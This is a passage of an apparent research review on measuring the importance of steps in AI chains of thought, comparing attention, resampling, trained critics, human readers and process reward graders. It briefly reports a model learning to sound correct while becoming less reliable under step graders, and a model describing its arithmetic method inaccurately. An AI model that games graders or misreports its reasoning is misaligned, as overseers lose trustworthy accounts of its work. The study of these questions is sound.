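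*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* tests these scores more directly. It trains models to write out only some tokens and do the rest of the reasoning in hidden states. Models were more accurate when they wrote out the tokens that LLMLingua-2 scores highest than when they wrote out random or low-scoring ones. The paper selects tokens within each step, because selecting from the whole chain often leaves tokens from only one or a few steps. If these scores are used to rank all the tokens in a long chain, the top-ranked ones are likely to cluster in the same way.

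### Attention as a substitute for importance

Guo and colleagues score each token of the chain by adding up the attention it receives from all the tokens of the final answer:

score of token j = Σ attention from answer token i to token j

One paper reports that only 21.1% of the tokens in a chain of more than 12,000 scored above the average, and takes this as evidence that most reasoning has little influence on the answer. But in any set of scores strongly skewed by a few high ones, most values are below the average, so the percentage is weak evidence about how much the lower-scoring tokens matter.

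Their second test is more informative. They kept the question and the top-scoring 30% of reasoning tokens and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy was close to that with the full chain and much higher than with random or low-scoring tokens. However, as in the deletion tests, the model may only be copying an answer stated in the chain, since the answer tokens probably attend to that statement and so it would score highly. A calculation in the middle of the chain could have produced the copied number and still receive almost no attention from the answer.

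These scores aren't available until the model has answered, so Guo and colleagues train a small network to predict them from each token's final hidden state. They use the predictions to decide which stored values to delete when the model's memory fills up. The 30% of tokens that the network scored highest included more than 80% of the tokens whose actual scores were in the top 20%. This result validates the network as a predictor of attention, but doesn't test whether attention measures importance.

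They ran an experiment relevant to that question, varying what the model kept in memory. The table shows the average accuracy (%) on six benchmarks.

| What stays in memory | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Question, recent text and top-scoring older tokens | 61.9 | 65.3 |
| Question and recent text | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| Question, recent text and random older tokens | 42.2 | 61.9 |

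Deleting all of the older reasoning, including every token the network had selected as critical, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. For the Llama model, keeping the selected tokens worked far better than keeping random ones, but mainly because keeping random ones did so much harm. Guo and colleagues suggest that redundant tokens mislead the model. Since accuracy fell so little without the selected tokens, the method's good accuracy is weak evidence for its ranking. The selected tokens may still have been important, because the model was still reasoning and could work out again what it had lost.

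Choi and colleagues score tokens while the model is still reasoning. Every 200 tokens, they insert a prompt telling the model that time is up and that it should summarize, followed by the marker that ends its reasoning. They record how much attention each earlier token receives from the marker and average these scores over each step. They then delete the lowest-scoring text from memory, starting with the steps that have the lowest averages, remove the prompt and let the model continue.

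With low-attention text deleted, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4%. Most of the increase came from small tests. On AMC 2023, which has 40 competition problems, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.5%, or three more correct answers. On MATH-500, the largest of the six, it rose from 87.0% to 87.2%, or one more correct answer out of 500. These results suggest that deleting low-attention text does little harm and may sometimes help. They don't show whether the text with the most attention determines the answer. Testing that would require changing the high-attention text and comparing the effect with that of the same change to low-attention text.

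## Whether readers can tell important steps from the text

A reasoning model working on a competition geometry problem wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" at step 220 of its chain of thought and "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" at step 305. Both read like routine self-checks. Du and colleagues found by resampling that the first did not change the probability of the model's final answer. The second, the self-check mentioned earlier, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

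A careful reader might have guessed that the second sentence mattered more, because it is more specific. But the chain has hundreds of steps, and when Du and colleagues asked a language model to find the important ones, it did not do so reliably. Most people who read chains of thought, and most language models that grade them, see only the text.

### Judges and critics

Du and colleagues tested two kinds of automated reader on a larger scale, using Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B for both. Judges were language models given a prompt but no special training. Critics were the same models after training on steps whose effects the researchers had measured. Every reader saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to be scored. Judges rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. Critics predicted the probability of the response's final answer after each step,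 and the difference between neighboring predictions gave the advantage.

The main test used responses from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and the labels came from the changepoint method described earlier. Du and colleagues trained the critics on 80% of the data from five sets of math problems, then tested them on the other 20% and on AMC 23, a set of competition problems not in the training data.

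Accuracy is useless as a measure here because only about 2% of these steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead used precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall, the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. Lowering the bar for flagging a step raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarizes this trade-off. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

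Even a perfect reader could not score 1 here, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, by splitting each prefix's 50 rollouts into two halves and testing how well one half predicts the labels computed from the other.

Suppose a chain has ten steps, and steps 3 and 7 are labeled consequential based on the second half of the rollouts. A ranking based on the first half puts step 3 first, step 5 second and step 7 third. Precision is 1/1 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 7. Their average, 0.83, approximates the PR-AUC and is the ceiling for this chain. A judge that ranks the two consequential steps fourth and eighth scores (1/4 + 2/8)/2, or 0.25, which is 30% of the ceiling.

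This version of the ceiling is conservative because the first half's estimates contain noise that a perfect predictor would not have, so a very good reader could exceed it. In the main test, the ceiling was about 0.6.

The judges did poorly. Their PR-AUC rose with model size, from 0.021 to 0.065 on the first test set and from 0.027 to 0.080 on AMC 23, but the ceiling was still six to nine times the best judge's score. When Du and colleagues instead had the judges estimate the answer's probability before and after the step, and took the difference, the results were no better than chance at any size. The errors in the two estimates are probably larger than the true difference, which is usually close to zero.

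Training helped much more on responses that ended in a wrong answer. On those, the critics' PR-AUC was 0.28 to 0.30 on the first test set and 0.18 to 0.32 on AMC 23, or roughly half the ceiling. On correct responses it was 0.065 to 0.10, or 10% to 20% of the ceiling. The next table shows the critics' precision on the 0.5% of steps they flagged most confidently.

| | Incorrect responses, first test set | Incorrect responses, AMC 23 | Correct responses, first test set | Correct responses, AMC 23 |
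|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the critics | 0.55–0.60 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.18–0.29 |
| Conservative ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

More than half of a critic's top flags in a failed response are right, so a critic can help someone decide which steps to resample first. But precision falls to about half the ceiling when the critic flags 2% of steps. In a correct response, even the top flags are mostly wrong.

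The pattern was the same when Qwen3-8B wrote the responses. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on, which is closer to how people use reasoning models, consequential steps were even rarer, so a random ranking would score only about 0.005. The ceiling fell to about 0.3, and critics trained on these chains scored 0.037 to 0.066 on the data most like their training set.

### Why wrong answers are easier to diagnose

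Du and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between correct and incorrect responses. One is that the step stating the final answer is easy to recognize and, in an incorrect response, often consequential. The critics could use this because they were given the correct answer and could therefore tell whether a response was wrong. Mistakes may also be easier to see than the insights that lead to a correct answer, and the text of a correct response may contain little information about which steps mattered.

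In another experiment, which helps separate the first two explanations, they trained and tested critics on how much each step changes the probability of the *correct* answer. The labels for correct responses should not change, because the outcome is the same as before. For incorrect responses, many final-answer steps no longer count as important, because stating a wrong answer often barely lowers this probability when the model was already unlikely to get the problem right. Steps where a mistake ruined a good chance of success still count.

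Relative to chance, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. If mistakes were easier to see than insights, they should still have done better on the incorrect ones, so this result favors the explanation based on final-answer steps. The evidence is not conclusive, because these critics had fewer consequential steps to learn from (about 800 in this model's data, compared with 2,400 before) and did worse overall. A more direct test of whether mistakes are easier to spot would remove the final-answer steps from the original test set, score the critics again, and compare their scores on steps that raise the chance of success with their scores on steps that lower it by the same amount.

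The third explanation rests mainly on the finding that larger critics did little better than small ones. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text holds little usable information, since even a very capable critic could not extract more. But the training responses came from at most 150 different problems, which may have limited critics of every size. If accuracy kept rising with more training problems, the text would contain more information than these critics found.

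Readers' ability to identify important steps is also probably limited, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, and the text shows only what it did write. Resampling one chain with two different models is one way to measure this limit. If different steps are consequential for each model, no reader could identify them without knowing which model was continuing the chain. Training an activation probe on the same labels as the critics would show whether the missing information is easier to find in the model's activations.

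### What human readers notice

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They collected chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school math problems. For each pair of sentences, they deleted the earlier one, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model generate the later sentence again. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. Levy and colleagues counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the two versions clearly differed and as no influence if they were nearly the same. They left out cases in between.

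They then recruited 80 people who had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if that earlier sentence were missing.

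Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a technical background did no better than others, and neither did those who used AI more often. Spending longer on a question did not help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One of their examples shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs 60-meter sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the options gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it makes no difference, presumably because the problem also states the length. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model begins with "So first, maybe I should find". In another question, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the correct choice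 is the opening remark "Okay, let's see", but the most popular choice was a calculation.

These are influences on which sentence the model writes next, and they may have little to do with how it solves the problem. Levy and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable next token, so when two openings for a sentence are almost equally likely, deleting a filler phrase can switch the model from one to the other. Like other methods that make single deletions, this one can also miss the importance of a fact that the text repeats. The models also solved all 15 problems every time, so few of these sentences could have decided an answer.

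The study is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict how deleting a sentence changes the next one, but weaker evidence that they cannot find the steps that determine an answer. To test the second claim, researchers would need to show people chains with measured jumps in the answer's probability, such as those of Du and colleagues, and ask them where the jumps are.

Participants also did better on questions from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen3 (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, so people may have followed a consistent but wrong rule, such as choosing the sentence with the most relevant fact.

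In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people which step of a solution led most directly to the final answer. The solutions were written by GPT-5, averaged about four steps, and were shown in six formats. Agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not measure which steps actually mattered, so the study does not show how often people were wrong. But when readers disagree this much about solutions of about four steps, one reader's judgment is a poor basis for ranking a chain of 144 sentences.

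The same people were much better at finding mistakes. When the researchers inserted one error into an ordinary step-by-step solution, participants picked the step containing it 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of correct solutions. They did worse with other formats. When the solution was split into a plan and its execution, the most popular format overall, they found the error 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of correct solutions.

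This fits the idea that mistakes are easier to see than insights, but it does not show that people can tell which mistakes matter. An inserted error is a clear contradiction in a short text. In real chains, a model may recover from a visible mistake, and the point after which it does not recover is often elsewhere, as Lin and colleagues found in their study of critical tokens.

### Readable text and useful text

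By the usual measures, chains of thought are very readable. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score correct responses from five reasoning models on hard science, math and puzzle benchmarks, using the 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage described earlier. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. The scores fell sharply when the researchers scrambled or encoded the text, so the test can detect unreadable reasoning. But neither scale measures whether a reader can tell which steps changed the answer.

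*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covers 14 models and reports that R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. A later research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reports that when the R1 experiment was rerun with a different hosting provider, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Some of the illegibility may therefore have come from the hosting, so anyone measuring legibility should record the provider and repeat the test with another one.

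A different approach is to test whether a reader can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small language models longer and longer beginnings of a chain and had them finish the problem from each one. A chain's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy over all these beginnings. The study covered about 84,000 chains from 12 reasoning models.

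More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th in transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, however, was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, so a capable model can write chains that help weaker ones. Longer chains generally had higher transfer utility. Transfer utility also strongly predicted how reliably a small model could flag wrong solutions to math problems, but not to graduate-level science questions once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length.

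A small model may also solve some problems without help. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by hiding the problem and having the reader predict the answer from a cut-off chain alone. In both tests, a rise in the reader's accuracy shows where the text became informative to that reader. The answer of the model that wrote the chain may have been fixed long before that point, or may still have been likely to change.

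Readable reasoning is not necessarily the best training material. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events. The training text was R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterward, or a correct solution that a program generated from the relevant facts. Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and training on the program's solutions gave some of the lowest.

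A separate group of 25 people rated each kind of text. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether they could follow every step without confusion, and the program's solutions scored 4.84. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that text can help a model without being clear to people. Length may explain part of the result, because R1's reasoning is verbose and the summaries were limited to 100 words. Comparing texts of the same length would show whether clarity itself affects training.

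### Grading reasoning one step at a time

These findings matter for process reward models, which score each step of a solution and often serve as a training signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical formula:

reward for step t = log q(step t is correct | question, steps 1 to t)

Here q is the grader's estimated probability that a step is correct. A step with q = 0.99 gets a reward of −0.01, close to the maximum of zero. A routine calculation can get this reward even if its advantage is zero. The two self-checks in the geometry chain should also get similar scores, since neither states anything false, although only one of them changed the outcome.

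Some graders could penalize the more valuable step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines the task as finding the first error and labels every prefix that contains an error as wrong. The geometry chain already contained the sign error when the model wrote step 305, which uncovered it. Under a strict reading of that definition, the prefix ending at step 305 is wrong, as are the prefixes ending at the steps that relied on the error.

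A grader of correctness can still be useful, since step-by-step supervision has been highly effective in mathematics, according to the textbook. But the textbook also warns that a grader may reward steps that merely look plausible, so that the model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current graders often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even in many failed solutions. Roytburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation between one such grader's scores and transfer utility, so high scores did not indicate which reasoning weaker models could use.

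A grader has to estimate advantage to reward the steps that made the difference, and the results of Du and colleagues suggest that this is hard to do from text. For the probability of a correct answer, the outcome most relevant to training, only 7% to 21% of the steps their critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, so most of the credit would go to the wrong steps. Their critics also saw the whole response and the correct answer, while a grader that follows the textbook formula sees only the text so far. Critics with much more training data might do better.

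*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a practical failure of this kind. The researchers tried many ways of rewarding individual steps in logic and algebra problems, including scores from a language model judge, but none gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes.

Measuring each step's effect avoids having to judge it from the text, but measurements that use little compute have their own problems. Du and colleagues point out that Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for labeling steps automatically, uses only 8 rollouts per step, and that a different model generates them. With 8 rollouts, the 95% margin on a change in probability is about 0.49 when the true probability is 0.5, so a single label is weak evidence about its step. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method, GRPO-VPS, which measures the model's own probability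 of the correct answer at the end of each step. This needs no rollouts, but it works like a forced answer, so it probably has the same bias toward calculations over plans.

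## Testing an importance ranking before relying on it

Every method described so far will rank the steps of any chain, even a chain in which no single step has a measurable effect. Five checks help show whether a ranking contains real information:

1. Repeat the measurement.
2. Compare the ranking with random order and with simple rules.
3. Compare it with a ranking from a second method.
4. Run controls whose results are known in advance.
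5. Repeat the work on other problems and other models.

This order saves work, because a ranking that changes when the researcher repeats the measurement can pass the later checks only by luck. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) uses a similar order for software that predicts how well students will do. It first tests whether a ranking of the software's inputs stays consistent across repeated runs, then whether removing the top inputs makes the predictions worse.

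### Repeat the measurement

If a ranking comes from rollouts, the researcher can divide them at random into two halves, rank the steps with each half, and correlate the two rankings. Each half has only half the data, so their correlation r understates the reliability of the full ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.40, the full ranking has a reliability of 0.57, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The top of the ranking needs its own check, because most steps score near zero and their order is largely chance. Two random selections of ten sentences from a chain of 144 share 0.7 sentences on average, so the ranking fails this check if the two halves' top-ten lists share only one or two sentences.

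Attention scores and gradients come out the same on every run, so an exact repeat doesn't test the ranking. The researcher can instead vary choices that shouldn't affect a sound ranking, such as how many attention heads to average. Bogdan and colleagues averaged 16 receiver heads for one model and 64 for another, where the larger number made the differences between sentence types clearer. They report that the same types scored highest either way.

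Repeating a measurement also shows which differences are too small to interpret. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to justify each step raised the share of necessary steps in a sentiment task from 14.1% to 15.4%. The standard prompt gave 10.8%, 11.9% and 14.1% in different parts of the paper, so the 1.3-point rise is weak evidence of an effect.

An importance ranking that is reliable when averaged over all chains could still differ between correct and incorrect ones, so it is worth checking them separately. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of ranking language models by how persuasive they are, gives an example of a similar split. One test had an overall reliability of 0.82, but its two personas ranked the models in weakly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.30).

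### Compare with random order and simple rules

A ranking should beat random order on the task used to judge it. The comparison needs many random orders, because a single one may be unusually good or bad. With 99 random orders, the ranking should beat at least 95 of them. Even a plausible ranking can fail to beat random order, as Gemini's did in the study by Nikankin and colleagues.

The random comparison also has to match the ranking in other respects. When Zhao, He and colleagues inserted the activations of high-scoring tokens into a run without a chain of thought, they also tested other activations of the same overall size. These recovered much less of the answer, so the effect didn't come just from inserting something large. For probes, Nikankin and colleagues used a model with random weights as a baseline. Probes trained on its activations did worse than probes trained on real models'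 activations, but still better than guessing. So only part of a probe's accuracy above 50% is evidence of something the model learned.

Position and sentence type provide stricter baselines. In the chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied, 15.5% of sentences were plans and 14.0% expressed uncertainty. These types had the highest average scores under resampling, so ranking them first, in random order, captures some of the pattern without measuring anything in the chain being ranked. A ranking fails this check if its advantage disappears when the researcher compares only sentences of the same type at similar positions.

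### Compare with a second method

The next table lists the published agreement figures. The first four rows compare different measures, and the last two compare a fast approximation with the exact version of the same measure.

| Comparison | Correlation | Shared top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | |
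| Receiver heads and blocking attention | 0.19 | |
| Necessity and sufficiency of single tokens | −0.07 | 28% of the top 30% |
| Fast and exact necessity | | 72% of the top 30%; 81% of the top 50% |
| Fast and exact sufficiency | | 68% of the top 30%; 76% of the top 50% |

Bogdan and colleagues, who produced the first three figures, consider the 0.20 correlation substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 chains, so the methods measure something in common. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects probably account for more of the total.

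For someone choosing which sentences to examine, though, 0.20 is very low. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about 17% of the sentences in the top tenth of one ranking will also be in the top tenth of the other, compared with 10% by chance. All three figures also concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show whether the methods agree about which sentences change the final answer.

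### Noise, definition and error

Two methods can disagree because their scores are noisy, because they define importance differently, or because one of them is biased. Reliability makes it possible to estimate the contribution of noise. As *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* explains, two noisy rankings can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

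highest expected correlation = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Dividing the observed correlation by this limit estimates what the correlation would be without noise. The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, and it is only approximate for rank correlations. In the persuasion study, the limit was at least 0.86 for the eight reliable methods, but their agreement was far lower, so noise wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

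Bogdan and colleagues report the reliability of their attention heads but not of their resampling scores, so the same calculation needs an assumption. Suppose a later sentence appears in 20% of rollouts, and the researcher compares 100 rollouts containing the earlier sentence with 50 that replace it. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true effects, so it depends on how much those effects vary:

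| Standard deviation of true effects | Reliability of resampling | Highest expected correlation | Estimate without noise, if 0.20 is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The last two columns don't account for noise in the blocking scores. If the true effects vary a lot, noise hardly matters and the disagreement between the methods is real. If most of the effects are tiny, noise could be masking good agreement between the methods. A split-half test on the existing rollouts would distinguish these cases.

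Sampling noise can't explain the 0.19 between receiver heads and blocked attention, because neither method samples anything when it scores a finished chain. It also can't explain the −0.07 between necessity and sufficiency, which Zhao, He and colleagues measured with exact interventions. The difference between those two definitions probably accounts for most of that gap. In one of their examples, necessity was highest for the numbers $4, 30 and $120, while words about buying and spending ranked higher on sufficiency. Removing a number damages the calculation, but a word about spending may be more useful to a model that has only the question.

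Bias is easiest to see when two methods share a definition. The fast, gradient-based version of necessity and the exact version do, so none of their disagreement comes from a difference in meaning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares another gradient method with the effects of editing tokens. Agreement was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because noise has more influence among the many low-scoring tokens. It is therefore best to report agreement separately for the whole ranking and for its top.

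Averaging absolute values can also bias a ranking. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each sentence's effects to compare resampling with receiver heads. Absolute values turn noise in either direction into a positive number, so under the assumptions above, a sentence with no effect would still score about 0.055 with 50 usable replacements and about 0.11 with only 10. This inflates the scores of calculation sentences, which have few different replacements, while receiver heads give them low scores. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may therefore come from the averaging.

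### What each method ranks highest

Differences between methods also change which kind of text appears to matter most.

| Method | Ranked highest | Position of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy pruning by likelihood | Equations, numbers and operators | At the top |
| Forced answers | Calculations | At the top |
| Resampling with replacements of different meaning | Plans, uncertainty and backtracking | Lower |
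| Receiver heads | Plans, uncertainty and self-checks | Near the bottom |
| Advantage, correct answers with thinking on | Uncertainty and calculations | Near the top |

The second, third and fourth rows come from the same chains, so the differences between them must come from the choice of method. The method also matters for self-checks, which get a lot of attention from receiver heads but have fairly low importance under resampling. A statement such as "planning steps matter most" is therefore incomplete without the method that produced it.

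Some of the contrast arises because greedy pruning ranks individual tokens. A planning sentence consists mostly of ordinary words that a reader could guess from the others, so the sentence can matter as a whole even if each word is easy to delete. The results also depend on which text is included. In the resampling study, statements of the final answer had the lowest importance, whereas Du and colleagues found that they were the type of step most often consequential in incorrect responses. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the model had settled on an answer, which would exclude most such statements.

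Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort the steps in their small sufficient sets by function and reached no clear result. A ranking may therefore be valid even if it doesn't favor any recognizable kind of sentence.

### Run controls with known results

A positive control contains an effect that the method should find. The lookup problems described earlier are suitable, and a version that states each result twice also tests how the method handles backups. If both copies of a result score near zero, the method can't identify information that the chain repeats.

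*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* includes a control of this kind, using reviews with either one cue or two conflicting cues, such as bad acting and a good story. Removing a step should matter more when the model has to weigh two cues. The share of necessary steps rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but for MiniMax-M2.5 it was 100% even with a single cue.

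The paper interprets the MiniMax result as genuine reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model often failed to return a readable answer after an edit, and the test counted this as a changed answer. When told to answer without reasoning, MiniMax chose correctly between "positive" and "negative" at most 1% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

The results for OpenAI's o4-mini raise the same concern. On that two-way task, removing one step changed its answer 88.3% of the time. Giving it only a single step led to the original answer just 1.6% of the time, though even an uninformative step should do so about half the time. The paper ranks o4-mini's reasoning as the most genuine of the 16 models, but these numbers could come largely from missing answers.

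As a negative control, the researcher can send back the complete, unedited steps and count how often the answer changes or is missing. If this happens nearly as often as after an edit, the edits aren't the cause.

If a step appears to have caused a failure, restarting just after it is a useful negative control. *PIVOT* (2026) did this with a small vision-language model in five environments, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers used a solver to find the pivotal step in failed runs, then let the model try again from that step. Retrying sometimes helps by luck, so an improvement alone proves little. When they restarted one step later, the improvement collapsed in all five environments, which is good evidence that the chosen step mattered.

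### Repeat on other problems and models

A ranking method with a large advantage on one benchmark can have only a small advantage on another. Zhao, He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on chains of thought shortened using several scoring methods. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the best method scored 15.3 points higher than the worst. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the same two methods were only 2.7 points apart. The MMLU-Pro average omits the most heavily shortened chains, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

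Changing the scoring model can also reorder the tokens. Singh and Hakkani-Tür pruned chains written by Qwen2.5-7B, using either the same model or the weaker Llama2-7B to choose which tokens to delete. Symbols survived longest in both cases, but names survived less often than average with Qwen as the scorer and more often with Llama. If a smaller model scores a larger model's chains to save money, the ranking will partly depend on the smaller model.

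Results for sentence types have been somewhat more stable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH and on MMLU, an older multi-subject benchmark, and many of the top sentences were again plans or reflections. But because it reused the method, it would also have reproduced any bias from sentence position. Du and colleagues found that step types ranked in a similar order across three sizes of Qwen3 on harder problems, but not on GSM8K. A ranking fails this check if its order reverses on new problems and the researcher can't predict when.

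### Accuracy after training on shortened chains

Many papers validate a token ranking by deleting the low-scoring tokens, training a model on what remains, and measuring its accuracy on new problems. This is a sensible test of training data, but it doesn't show which tokens the original model used. Training changes the model's weights, and at test time the model writes new chains. The trained model may have learned to compensate internally for the missing tokens, or to solve problems by a different route.

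In Singh and Hakkani-Tür's main experiments, one model wrote the chains and a different model, the student, learned from them. Their joint objective also produced better training data than their answer-only objective, so judging the rankings by the student's accuracy would make the one less focused on the answer look like the better measure of what determines the answer.

Training on shortened chains can beat training on complete ones, as it did for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 with the method of Zhao, He and colleagues. The complete chains contained everything the original model had used, so the gain must have come from something other than preserving that information. The limit of 1,024 generated tokens may have contributed, because it favors a model that writes less.

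To find out what the original model relied on, the researcher must test it without changing its weights. The researcher edits high-ranked parts and comparable low-ranked parts of new chains, then compares the effects on the model's answers. These edits should differ from those that produced the ranking, or the test will repeat the same mistakes.

### The narrow range of the evidence

Most of the detailed measurements come from open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, solving mathematics problems with checkable answers. Many also come from selected chains. Bogdan and colleagues tried 1,000 problems ten times each and kept only 10 of medium difficulty, where a single step has the most room to change the answer. The large effects in such studies are weak evidence of how often single steps matter in ordinary use.

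*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through their public interfaces for about $1 to $2 per model and task. But it edited short explanations that the models wrote on request, because companies often hide the full chain of thought. A model that receives an edited explanation can do more hidden reasoning before it answers, so the results don't show which parts of the hidden reasoning mattered. The results also depend on the prompt. A different request for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's share of necessary steps from 11.9% to 20.6%, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

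Rollouts are harder to scale to agents because agent runs are long. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), they often have 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. For a run of 50 turns and 300,000 tokens, 100 rollouts from each turn would involve about 750 million tokens, compared with 30 million for the average math chain discussed earlier. Each rollout also needs its own copy of the environment, restored to its state at the turn where the rollout starts.

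Comparing an agent's steps one by one may not work. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web agent had chosen at the start and reran the agent. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words. A later step in one run, such as step 5, then has no real counterpart in the other. Researchers can still compare how the runs end, as *PIVOT* did. The agent experiments with DeepSeek V4 Flash described earlier also measured whole runs. Neither provides a tested ranking of the reasoning sentences in a long run by a frontier agent.

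### Evidence needed for each use

How much of this testing is necessary depends on how much harm a wrong ranking would do. An engineer who uses a ranking to shorten chains of thought can measure the loss of accuracy directly and doesn't need to know why a token mattered. Claims about safety need far more testing, especially claims that a sentence had no effect. If a harmful action appears in none of 300 rollouts, its true rate could still be about 1%, and a model in wide use may face the same situation many thousands of times.

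| Use | Least evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Accuracy on new problems of the intended kind, compared with random and numbers-first deletion at the same output length | Low scores when deleting one step at a time |
| Debugging a failed chain | New rollouts from just before and just after the suspected step, with enough of them to detect the claimed effect | A language model's opinion, or the lowest point on a noisy curve |
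| Grading steps for training | Agreement with new rollout labels, separately for correct and incorrect chains, and better results than rules based on position and type; then a comparison with rewarding only the final answer | High scores for steps that look correct |
| Safety claims | Tests on the same model and its actual reasoning, in realistic situations; two methods with different weaknesses; removal of all restatements together; positive and negative controls; an upper limit on any effect reported as absent | Results from a smaller model, a single attention or gradient score, or edits to an explanation written on request |

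## What importance measurements show about faithfulness

A researcher who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model acted assumes that the stated reasons caused the action. Importance measurements can test part of this assumption. If a stated reason drove a decision, removing it should change the decision, unless something else in the chain has the same effect. To study causes that the chain never mentions, researchers introduce a known one, such as a hint or a candidate's name, and trace how it affects the text and the answer.

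### Reading an effect, or the lack of one

As the Catalan example showed, text can matter a great deal to the answer and still misdescribe how the model worked. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's features worked like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, while others calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it added digit by digit and carried. If a model wrote such a description and then used the sum in a longer problem, the final answer would depend heavily on the sum, even though the description left out part of the method.

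A step with no measured effect is harder to interpret, because at least three different situations produce the same result.

| Why the step has no effect | Example | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant: other text does the same job | A number that the chain states twice | Change every copy together |
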